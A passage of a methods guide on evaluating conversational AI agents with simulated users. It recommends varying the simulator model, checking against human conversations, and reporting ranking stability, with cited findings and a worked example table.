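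2. Vary the model that plays the user. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a model's τ²-bench retail score rising from 57.0% to 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer. At least one simulator should come from a different family than the agents. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle people's emotions, two simulators each gave their own model a higher score. Without those two models, their rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.93.

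3. Run a subset with people. Use at least two agents, unlike the two τ-bench studies, so that there is a ranking to check. If two agents succeed on around 60% of tasks, each needs about 190 independent conversations before a 10-point gap is twice its standard error. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce that number.

4. Report whether the ranking holds, and for which pairs of agents. Bodhwani and colleagues ranked 25 agent configurations by a model judge's scores and by τ²-bench's reward. The rankings had a correlation of 0.94, and 0.93 when another model played the customer. But among pairs whose rewards differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the agent with the lower reward 31% of the time. Both rankings came from simulated conversations, so this result doesn't replace the comparison with people.

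Suppose a builder follows these steps with three agents and 200 human conversations per agent, and gets these success rates:

| Agent | First simulator | Second simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 74% | 57% |
| B | 64% | 77% | 55% |
| C | 45% | 58% | 41% |

The builder can report that A and B both did better than C, since the gaps are large with both simulators and with people. The order of A and B is still unsettled because the two simulators rank them differently and the human results differ by only two points. For a benchmark about recovery, the builder should make the same comparison for questions asked, errors repaired and errors disclosed.
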